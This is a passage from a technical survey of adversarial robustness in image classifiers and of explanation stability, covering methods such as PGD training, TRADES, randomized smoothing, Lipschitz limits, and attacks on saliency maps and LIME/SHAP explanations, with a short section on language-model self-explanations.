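3. If a value has moved further from the original than epsilon, pull it back to the limit.
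4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, keeping their correct labels.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The attack might start at 103, then move to 105 and 107. The next step would reach 109, which is over the limit of 108, so the attack sets the pixel to 108. Mądry and colleagues used this budget and step size for CIFAR-10, with seven steps per image.

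The weight update treats the perturbed image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is the worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. At the worst perturbation, a slight shift either barely changes the loss or exceeds the allowed size, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because networks with ReLUs aren't smooth and the search finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily in the experiments.

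The search could also get stuck at a perturbation much less harmful than the worst one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. The team conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network that resists this one should resist the others too.

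Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on clean images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network was 98.8% accurate on clean digits and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they tried, with a budget of 0.3.

### Separating accuracy from stability

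A network can fail under attack because it was wrong from the start, or because it was right and the perturbation changed its answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use this to split the robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that a change of at most epsilon can move to a different class. If a network misclassifies 150 of 1,000 images and an attacker can cause errors on another 350 with such changes, its robust error is 15% + 35% = 50%.

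Reducing clean error can increase robust error. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width epsilon, which alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier has a clean error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within epsilon of the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error and a robust error of 50% each. A developer choosing between them has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

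Their training method, TRADES, makes this choice explicit. Its loss for an input x is

loss(prediction for x, correct label) + β × loss(prediction for x′, prediction for x),

where x′ is the perturbed input whose prediction differs most from the one for x. The first term rewards accuracy on clean inputs. The second rewards giving similar predictions for x and x′, whether or not they are correct, and β sets its weight. Standard adversarial training has only one term, which compares the prediction for the perturbed input with the correct label.

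The table shows the effect of β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each further point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 15, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The size of the loss evidently depends on the task, which fits the view that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data constructed by Tsipras and colleagues isn't equally severe everywhere.

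TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a larger network and a β of 6. Zhang and colleagues list 87.3% and 47.0% for standard adversarial training under the same kind of attack, so TRADES had 2.4 points lower clean accuracy and 9.6 points higher robust accuracy. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares the two losses on six datasets, starting from 40 pretrained networks, and also finds that TRADES does better overall, especially in large networks.

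### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier that handles random noise well into one that provably resists small perturbations chosen by an attacker. The smoothed classifier runs many copies of an input, each with Gaussian noise added, through an ordinary network and returns the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the input to change the returned class.

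Let p be the probability that the network predicts the leading class when noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. Moving the input by a distance r moves all of its noisy copies by r. With two classes, the prediction stays the same as long as the network still assigns more than half of the noisy copies to the leading class.

The proof bounds how quickly that share could fall, given only p. The share falls fastest if all the network's other answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move, on the side the cloud moves toward. When the cloud moves, points farther in that direction gain the most probability relative to what they had, so any other arrangement with the same p would lose votes more slowly.

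If this flat boundary is at distance D, the noise stays on the near side with probability p when

D = σ × z(p),

where z is the normal quantile that Ford and colleagues used. After the move, the boundary is D − r away, and the leading class keeps more than half of the vote as long as r is less than D. The guaranteed radius is therefore σ × z(p).

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the quantile is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. If an attacker moves the input by 0.5, the boundary is still at least 0.66 away, or 1.33 standard deviations, so the leading class still gets at least 91% of the vote. Ford and colleagues had to assume a flat boundary to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Here, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape and a network of any size. But the guarantee applies to the vote, and the network itself may still be fragile.

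Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the leading class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on p. This leaves up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 to the leading class, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8 × σ.

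More noise allows a larger guaranteed radius but obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on images with the same level of noise used for smoothing, because a network trained only on clean photographs may misclassify noisy ones. The table gives some of their ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one shown.

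| σ | Accuracy without perturbations | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The radius is a Euclidean length. A change of length 1 can alter one pixel value by 255 brightness steps or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. But changing all 150,528 values in an ImageNet image by one step gives a length of about 1.5, which is outside the radius of 1.16 in the example. The guarantee is therefore strong for changes to a small part of an image and weak for faint changes spread over all of it.

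### Limiting the steepness

A developer can also make predictions more stable by training a network to have large margins and a small Lipschitz constant L, because a prediction with margin m can't change within a distance of m/L from the input. One way is to build a limit on L into the network by scaling down the weights of any layer that could amplify a change. If no layer can amplify a change, the whole network can't either, so its L is at most 1. Once L is known, certifying a prediction requires only its margin, which takes one run of the network instead of 100,000.

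A small L isn't enough, because a network that gives every input the same scores has an L of 0 and is useless. Training has to increase the margin relative to L. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points to Lipschitz margin training, which makes this ratio an explicit requirement. The bounds can also be too loose to be useful, as they were for AlexNet, and Cohen and colleagues note that this is common in networks flexible enough for difficult tasks.

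A softer approach penalises steep changes in a network's output during training but doesn't rule them out. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) use a network that converts each image into a list of numbers, followed by a simple classifier that compares this list with typical examples of each class. They add Gaussian noise to the training images and penalise the network whenever its output moves more than L times as far as its input.

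Khan and colleagues prove that if the network satisfies this limit around an image, and the simple classifier's answer is stable within a distance ε of the network's output, then the whole model is stable within ε/L of the image. With an ε of 0.6 and an L of 2, the safe distance is 0.3. But the training checks the limit only at random points, so it doesn't prove the limit holds everywhere. They therefore describe the robustness they measured as empirical rather than certified.

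Random checks can also miss the direction in which a network is steepest, for the same reason that random noise rarely flips an answer. If a network is steep in only one of the 784 directions of an MNIST image, a random check typically underestimates its steepness by a factor of about 28. The penalty still helped on MNIST, where the combined model was about 53% accurate under a projected gradient attack with a budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of the models without the penalty essentially collapsed. The adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues did much better even with a larger budget of 0.3, although its architecture was different. Adding random noise takes much less computation than searching for the worst perturbation, but it gave much less protection in this comparison.

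### Testing a defence

Testing a defence only with a weak attack can make it look far more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested one TRADES network, with a β of 1, against several attacks. Its accuracy was 84% under an attack by Carlini and Wagner, 59% under DeepFool, and 49% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Increasing the number of steps to 1,000 reduced the last figure by only a quarter of a percentage point.

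Some defences also make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the network more stable, which is called gradient masking. For example, if a program rounds every pixel value before passing the image to a network, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack then has no gradient to follow, but a slightly larger change may still flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences of this kind whose accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% once other researchers designed attacks to get around them.

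AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that reduces the risk of such mistakes. Some of the attacks use the network's gradients, but one uses only its outputs, so masking the gradients isn't enough to defeat the set. AutoAttack also adjusts its own step sizes, so researchers can't weaken it by tuning them badly. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks.

Khan and colleagues report that Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, ran it on 49 published defences in 2020. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case. It fell by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare defences at fixed budgets. A high score is still only an upper estimate of robustness, and a new defence may need an attack designed specifically for it.

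Observing how an attack proceeds does not replace measuring how often it succeeds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on images of clothing and recorded every step of the attacks on them. Networks trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 differed substantially in robust accuracy, but during an attack their losses rose in similar ways and their gradients changed direction by about the same amount. The number of steps before the prediction changed distinguished the networks better.

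Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8%. One network that Salvatore and colleagues compared in 2026 had 71%, still far below the clean accuracy of about 95% that ordinary training had already reached in 2017.

### Costs beyond clean accuracy

Adversarial training takes longer because every weight update requires an attack first. With seven attack steps, each update needs eight gradients per image instead of one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses ten steps and estimates that training takes about ten times as long as ordinary training, which matches the timings in PRBench. Zhang and colleagues cite later methods that remove most of the extra time.

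Randomized smoothing shifts most of the computation from training to prediction. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images one after another would take about two months, but they certified only 500. Predicting without a certificate requires far fewer noisy copies of the image and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. With so few copies, however, the method gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote across copies was too close. An attacker could also force this outcome by deliberately making the vote close.

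Training on an attack that needs less computation can make a network overfit to that attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on the one-step gradient-sign attack with large perturbation budgets learned to handle its perturbations but had no robustness to projected gradient descent and did poorly on clean images. The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them without becoming stable in other directions. With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to find nearly the same perturbation as many steps, so one-step training can work.

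More data can help, and not all of it needs labels. The stability term in TRADES compares two predictions by the same network, so it also works on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version that also uses an ordinarily trained network to label the extra images. The robust network then learns to match those labels on clean images and to keep its predictions stable when the images change slightly. Developers don't have to label the extra images by hand, but they still have to collect them, and the robust network may learn the other network's mistakes.

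Robustness also tends to be limited to perturbations like those used in training. On MNIST, the accuracy of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 dropped sharply just beyond that budget. Robustness also depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. Training a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value exposes it to faint changes across all 3,072 values, which can have a Euclidean length of 1.7. It doesn't expose the network to a change of half the brightness range in a single value, although that change has a length of only 0.5. Training against the longer perturbation doesn't guarantee resistance to the shorter one, because they point in different directions.

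Developers rarely know in advance which perturbations a system will meet, so results for only the perturbations used in training can be misleading. For example, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks worse on fog and contrast changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests networks on more than the perturbations they trained on. The networks trained with a limit of 4/255 on the largest single change. They were also tested on attacks limited by Euclidean length, attacks limited by the sum of all changes, and 11 types of corruption like those in ImageNet-C.

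### Does stable fitting need larger networks?

Robust networks may also have to be much larger. Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest MNIST networks gave the same answer for every digit after adversarial training, although ordinary training made them accurate. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a general result that may help explain why network size matters.

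A model generally needs about n parameters to fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke showed that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of input dimensions. If the model has p parameters and fits noisy labels more closely than the true pattern behind them would, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(n × d/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. For 60,000 examples with 784 dimensions each, a model with 60,000 parameters has an L of at least about 28. Getting the limit down to 1 takes about 47 million parameters.

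The proof relies on a property called isoperimetry. In high dimensions, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value at almost every input. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and consider a single function chosen in advance. To fit the labels, it would have to be near +1 on about half the examples and near −1 on the rest, but at least one of these values must be rare. The chance that it fits all n examples is therefore at most about exp(−n × d/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

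exp(p − n × d/L²).

This is tiny unless p is at least n × d/L², which rearranges to the limit above. The limit is essentially the best possible, because Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function that fits the data with n × (d + 1) parameters. The function stores every example and places a smooth bump around it. It would be little use on new inputs, so having enough parameters for smooth fitting doesn't guarantee a good classifier.

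Bubeck and Sellke also give an estimate, which they call highly speculative, that robust ImageNet models need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. For d, they use an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 values in an image, since photographs don't vary freely in every direction. But they also cite an estimate of only about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With 14 million images, that would give about 560 million parameters, which is within the range of the networks already in use. The true requirement is therefore very uncertain.

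The result also depends on the distribution of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that without the isoperimetry assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises that paper's general lower limit on L as growing like n^(1/d). For 60,000 examples in 784 dimensions, this is about 1.01, which hardly restricts the model. Bubeck and Sellke note that developers may also avoid the problem by stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise. Compressing a large robust network into a small one doesn't avoid the problem, because the limit applies to the small network almost unchanged.

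### Stability for classifiers that jump

The original law concerns functions whose outputs vary smoothly, but a classifier's answer jumps from one class to another, which makes its Lipschitz constant infinite. The classifier's underlying scores may be smooth, but rescaling them changes their Lipschitz constant. Von Berg and colleagues therefore measure class stability, which is the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different answer.

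They prove a version of the law for any finite set of classifiers, again assuming isoperimetry. If a classifier fits its training labels better than any in the set could predict new ones, its class stability is at most about

√(p/(n × d)),

times a constant that depends on how much better it fits. Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set, which plays the role of the number of parameters. (A second limit, of order 1/√d, applies when p is small.) With p close to n, the average distance to a different answer is at most of order 1/√d, so it shrinks as the dimension grows. Keeping it constant requires a p of about n × d, as in the original law.

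This version covers networks whose internal units jump between values, such as spiking networks. For infinite sets of classifiers, von Berg and colleagues again require smooth scores and use a stricter measure, the average margin divided by L. This equals the average of the safe distance m/L, so it can't exceed the class stability.

High class stability doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy, however, because it is an average, and some inputs can be fragile even when the average is high. If 90% of inputs are at distance 1 from a different answer and the other 10% are almost on the boundary, the class stability is about 0.9, but an attacker can still flip 10% of the answers with tiny changes to the inputs.

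In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths until they fitted at least 99% of the training labels. Wider networks had higher class stability, though the gains levelled off. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks reached only about 50% test accuracy, so the trend may not carry over to better classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues estimated the distance from each input to a changed prediction by attacking the networks with gradually larger perturbations, and a stronger attack might find shorter distances. The theory gives a minimum network size for stable fitting, but the researchers leave open whether ordinary training makes a network of that size stable.

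## Can an explanation change when the prediction does not?

An explanation can change, sometimes completely, when the prediction does not. After a slight change to the input, a classifier may keep the same answer, and even the same confidence, while the feature attribution that explains the answer moves to a different part of the image. This happens partly because of how researchers compute attributions.

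### Four ways to score an input

The simplest way to explain a prediction is to take the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the input. This gives the weights of a linear classifier, but for a network it describes the model's behaviour only at a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the only input and changing it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

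"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proposed integrated gradients instead. This method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the input. It then multiplies each entry of the average by the change in that input number from the baseline. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

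*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs only the model's outputs to explain a prediction. It makes many altered copies of the input, by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

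The Shapley value method, which comes from game theory, adds features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output that each feature causes. Suppose a model outputs the lower of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of 0. Whichever input is added first leaves the output at 0, and the other then raises it to 1, so each gets half the credit. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the lower of the two all along the straight line from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example and admit that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

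Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP, the Shapley method from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), fills the gaps with typical values and averages the outputs. Because 30 features have more than a billion subsets, a common version called Kernel SHAP tries only a sample of them and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method relies on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods can therefore disagree substantially even when the input has not changed.

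### A stable output with an unstable slope

Consider the function

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x).

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x) is a straight line with a ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.01. Its slope, which is the gradient attribution, is 1 + 2 cos(200x). Between x = 0 and x = 0.0157, the output hardly changes, rising from 0 to 0.0157, but the attribution changes sign, from 3 to −1.

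A prediction based on this function can still be very stable. If the model picks a class whenever f(x) is above −0.5, the margin at x = 0 is 0.5. The slope never exceeds 3, so the predicted class can't change within a distance of 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17. This distance is more than ten times the one that reversed the explanation.

The maximum slope limits how fast the output can change, and the maximum curvature limits how fast the slope, or gradient, can change. Here the slope is at most 3, but the curvature reaches 400. Replacing the ripple with 0.001 sin(2000x) makes it ten times smaller, yet the slope still swings between 3 and −1, now within a distance of 0.00157. Two functions can therefore have almost identical outputs everywhere but very different gradients.

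For a model with one input, the integrated gradients attribution can't change unless the prediction does, because it equals the model's output minus its output at the baseline. With many inputs, only the sum of the attributions has to equal that difference, so attribution can still shift from one pixel to another while the prediction stays the same.

For a model with many inputs, the curvature is a table of second derivatives called the Hessian. A small perturbation changes the gradient by approximately the Hessian multiplied by the perturbation. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient never changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) argue in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that high dimension makes the gradient of a nonlinear model more sensitive, because many tiny input changes can add up in the gradient as they do in the score. Their example is a single weighted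 sum passed through a nonlinear function. In that model, every entry of the gradient grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. The example explains how the entries can change in size, but a change in the ranking requires a more complicated network.

In a ReLU network, the curvature is zero within each linear piece, and the gradient jumps at the borders between pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured large differences in gradient along the path from images to their attacked versions, which suggests that an explanation could vary a lot over such a distance.

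### Changing the map but not the label

Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on 512 ImageNet photos that a small network called SqueezeNet classified correctly. They computed maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input. Their attack worked like projected gradient descent, but instead of the loss, it increased a measure of how much the map had changed, such as how far its centre had moved. It ran for 300 rounds and could change each pixel value by at most eight brightness steps. For each photo, they picked the version whose map had changed most among those that kept the original label.

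The attack changed the maps substantially but left the labels the same and barely changed the confidence. In one photo of a trailer truck, it moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack.

Even when Ghorbani and colleagues changed the pixels at random, moving each value up or down by eight steps, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. That figure makes the maps seem less stable than they look, because a pixel can drop out of the top 1,000 when a neighbour replaces it, and the random changes didn't substantially alter a map's overall shape. The attacks are better evidence that an explanation can change, since they moved whole regions of the map.

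The problem affects influence functions as well as maps. An influence function explains a prediction by listing the training examples that affected it most. In a test with roses and sunflowers, after a one-step attack of the same size, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the map they wanted. They adjusted an image to make this sum small:

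(distance from the new map to the target map)² + γ × (change in the network's output)²,

where γ sets the importance of keeping the output fixed. In one example, a photo of a dog received the explanation map of a cat. In another, the map spelled out a sentence stating that someone had manipulated the explanation.

They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six attribution methods, using VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network. Every image kept its predicted label, the median change in the output was around 0.001, and the maps closely resembled their targets. Results were similar on three other network designs. Like Ghorbani and colleagues, they had to replace the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search, because a ReLU's second derivative is zero, which leaves the attack without a useful gradient. They then checked the altered images on the original network.

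All inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map of hills. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface. Where the surface bends sharply, moving a short distance along it can turn the gradient a lot without changing the output. For example, if a contour bends like a circle with a radius of 0.01, moving 0.0157 along it turns the gradient by 90 degrees. A gradient that pointed entirely along one input number can then point entirely along another.

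Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature of the surface multiplied by the distance travelled along it. This limit holds for networks with smooth units and becomes useless as the units approach ReLUs, because the kinks have unlimited curvature. An upper limit can't show that the attacks exploit curvature, but the original explanations reappeared when the researchers recomputed the maps on a smoothed copy of the network, which supports this idea. The theorem covers only the gradient method, although the attacks worked on the other methods too.

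### Instability in LIME and SHAP

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, looked for pairs of nearby inputs with very different explanations. They divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input and searched for the largest value within a distance of 0.1. On a simple two-dimensional problem, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points.

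They also added Gaussian noise to an MNIST digit. The classifier's confidence barely changed, but some explanations changed greatly, especially those from LIME and from a method that covers parts of the image in turn. For an ImageNet photo of a bull mastiff, they found a nearly indistinguishable copy with a very different gradient map. The network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one version and 0.7307 for the other.

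Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods like LIME and SHAP are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. They searched with only 40 tries per input for LIME and SHAP, compared with 200 for the other methods, so they may have understated the difference. They could also have overstated it, because the search didn't require the prediction to stay the same and because LIME and SHAP can give different explanations for the same input. If two runs on one input differ by 0.05, comparing inputs 0.01 apart can give a ratio of explanation change to input change of about 5 even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

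### The model or the explainer?

An unstable explanation can come from the model's curvature, from random sampling inside the program that computes the explanation, or from a real change in which parts of the input the model uses. Sampling noise is the easiest to detect, because the explanation changes when someone reruns the program on the same input.

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later tests showed that this depends on the problem. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a test that ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset and kept the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. More samples reduce this noise, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough.

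Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found a case where LIME's explanations varied little between runs. They trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk records. LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age.

But an explanation can be wrong even when repeated runs agree on it. Zhang and colleagues also built a problem with eight features and six regions, where only three features affected the answer within each region. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions rather than the ones that affected the answer within them. For one region, sampling from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide recovered the correct features. Rerunning LIME with the default width would not have revealed this error.

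The amount of sampling noise in SHAP also varies. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) includes an example in which every feature missed the top three in at least two of five runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares sampling noise with differences between models for 435 feature pairs. Kernel SHAP's noise made the order unstable in 11% of pairs, and using four times as many background samples reduced this to 4%. Across 20 separately trained networks, the order was unstable in 87% of pairs. When two features carry much the same information, different networks can rely on different ones, and more sampling does not remove that disagreement.

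A real change in what a model uses can also occur between two inputs. Suppose a lender's model outputs the lower of two credit ratings. One applicant has ratings of 1 and 1.02, and another has 1.02 and 1, so both get an output of 1. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first rating for one applicant and to the second for the other. This is useful to the applicants, because each can raise the output only by improving the lower rating. Shapley values give half the credit to each rating in both cases, which is more stable but hides the difference.

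Curvature is harder to separate from a real change, since the gradient is correct at both points. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at each input, and that the network itself is fragile. One way to tell curvature from a real change is to change a feature by an amount that matters in practice. In the rippled function, setting x to 0 from either 1 or 1.0157 lowers the output by about 1, so the model relies on x to about the same extent at both points, even though the slope differs.

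### Should an explanation report the model's reliance on noise?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. They imagine a classifier that relies on both the object in a picture and background noise, where the noise that matters varies from picture to picture. Their answer depends on what the explanation is for. A developer looking for faults needs an exact account of what influenced the output, including the noise. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the pictures needs to know which parts the model uses consistently, and they argue that this explanation may have to be even more robust than the model.

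An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows how restricting an explanation to sensible words could hide a fault from a developer. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" belonged to the atheism class. The classifier relied on these words consistently, whereas reliance that differs from picture to picture is harder to show, because any single map will contain details that don't apply to the next picture.

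In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) want attribution maps to stay the same under small input changes that don't affect the decision, but to change when an attack alters it. I think this is reasonable for warning a user about an attack, but it doesn't show that a prediction is fragile before it changes. A smooth map can make a fragile prediction look better founded than it is. A developer could avoid this by showing the average attribution over nearby inputs together with how much it varies among them.

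### Reasons given by language models

A language model can also explain its answer in words. It generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer, so the stated reason may not describe what caused the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision. Small edits to the input can also change the decision, which makes it harder to test whether the reasons stay the same when the input is reworded. A fair test would compare reasons only where the answer stayed the same, and would repeat each wording several times to measure the random variation in the model's text.

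The closest recent evidence comes from changing the surrounding text rather than rewording a question. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how aversive their situation was and could call a tool named "reset_state", which had no effect on the task. Claude Opus 4.5's rating fell from 4.00 at the reset call to 2.55 at the next call, and was still 2.67 four calls later. GPT-5.1's fell only from 2.08 to 1.72 and was back at 2.02 after three more calls. The paper treats the drops as a failure because the task hadn't changed, but the tool call added text to the model's input, so the model's internal state may have changed too. The models also gave ratings rather than reasons for an answer.

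Stated reasons can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) finds that they helped both people and language-model judges predict a model's answers to altered versions of a question. The benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. It was greatest when the model's original answer was wrong, because readers were then less likely to assume that the model would repeat it.

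## Do robust models give more stable explanations?

Robust models often give more stable explanations, but robustness doesn't guarantee it. A model's predictions can withstand attacks even if its gradient changes direction quickly, which makes explanations based on the gradient unstable. Explanations that work by removing features are guaranteed to be stable as long as the model's output can't change too steeply anywhere.

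### Flatter losses and steadier gradients

Adversarial training keeps the loss low even at the worst allowed perturbation of each training input. If each input value can change by at most epsilon, the loss can rise by about epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient has 3,072 entries, so if their average absolute value is 0.05, a limit of 8/255 allows a rise of about 4.8. To keep the rise below 0.5, training has to reduce that average to about 0.005. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, plot the loss around CIFAR-10 images and find that it is indeed flatter in adversarially trained networks.

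But a small gradient can still change direction, and a map depends on the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. For example, the ripple in the earlier function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x) reverses the slope but barely changes the score. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing from it, and removing it would barely reduce the adversarial training loss.

The evidence on gradient explanations is mixed. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training made these explanations more stable and more faithful, meaning they better predicted how the model responded to input changes. The review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) even claims that all findings in the literature tie the robustness of explanations to that of the model.

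Robust models don't always give more stable explanations. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) attacked the gradient explanations of models for tabular data and counted how many of the eight top-ranked features stayed in the top eight. On Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, 87.6% stayed for an ordinary model but 68.4% for one labelled "AT", the usual abbreviation for adversarial training. On two other datasets, the AT model did slightly worse or the same. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) also warns that the benefits seen in images may not carry over to other kinds of data.

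### Maps that look like the object

Robust image models also tend to have gradients that look more like the object in the picture. This is easy to prove for a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term. The distance from an image to the boundary equals the length of the image's component along the gradient. If an image has a length of 20 and is 0.5 from the boundary, that component is only 2.5% of the image's length. At a distance of 5, it is 25%. Among images of equal length, greater robustness therefore means a closer match between image and gradient.

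*An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives less formal evidence for deep networks. It compares explanations of two AlexNets' predictions for a deer photo. The area highlighted for the ordinary network included some background. The area highlighted for the adversarially trained network covered only the deer, including a leg that the other explanation had missed.

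An explanation map can look right to a person without being faithful to the model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies training that uses explanations to steer networks away from misleading cues such as backgrounds. In one experiment, the training improved accuracy and shifted the explanations towards the foreground, but a measure of faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods tested.

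### Equal robustness, different explanations

Chen and colleagues tested the link between the two kinds of robustness by attacking explanations. They altered one image to bring its explanation map as close as possible to another image's map, then measured the squared distance remaining between the two. They counted a larger distance as greater explanation robustness.

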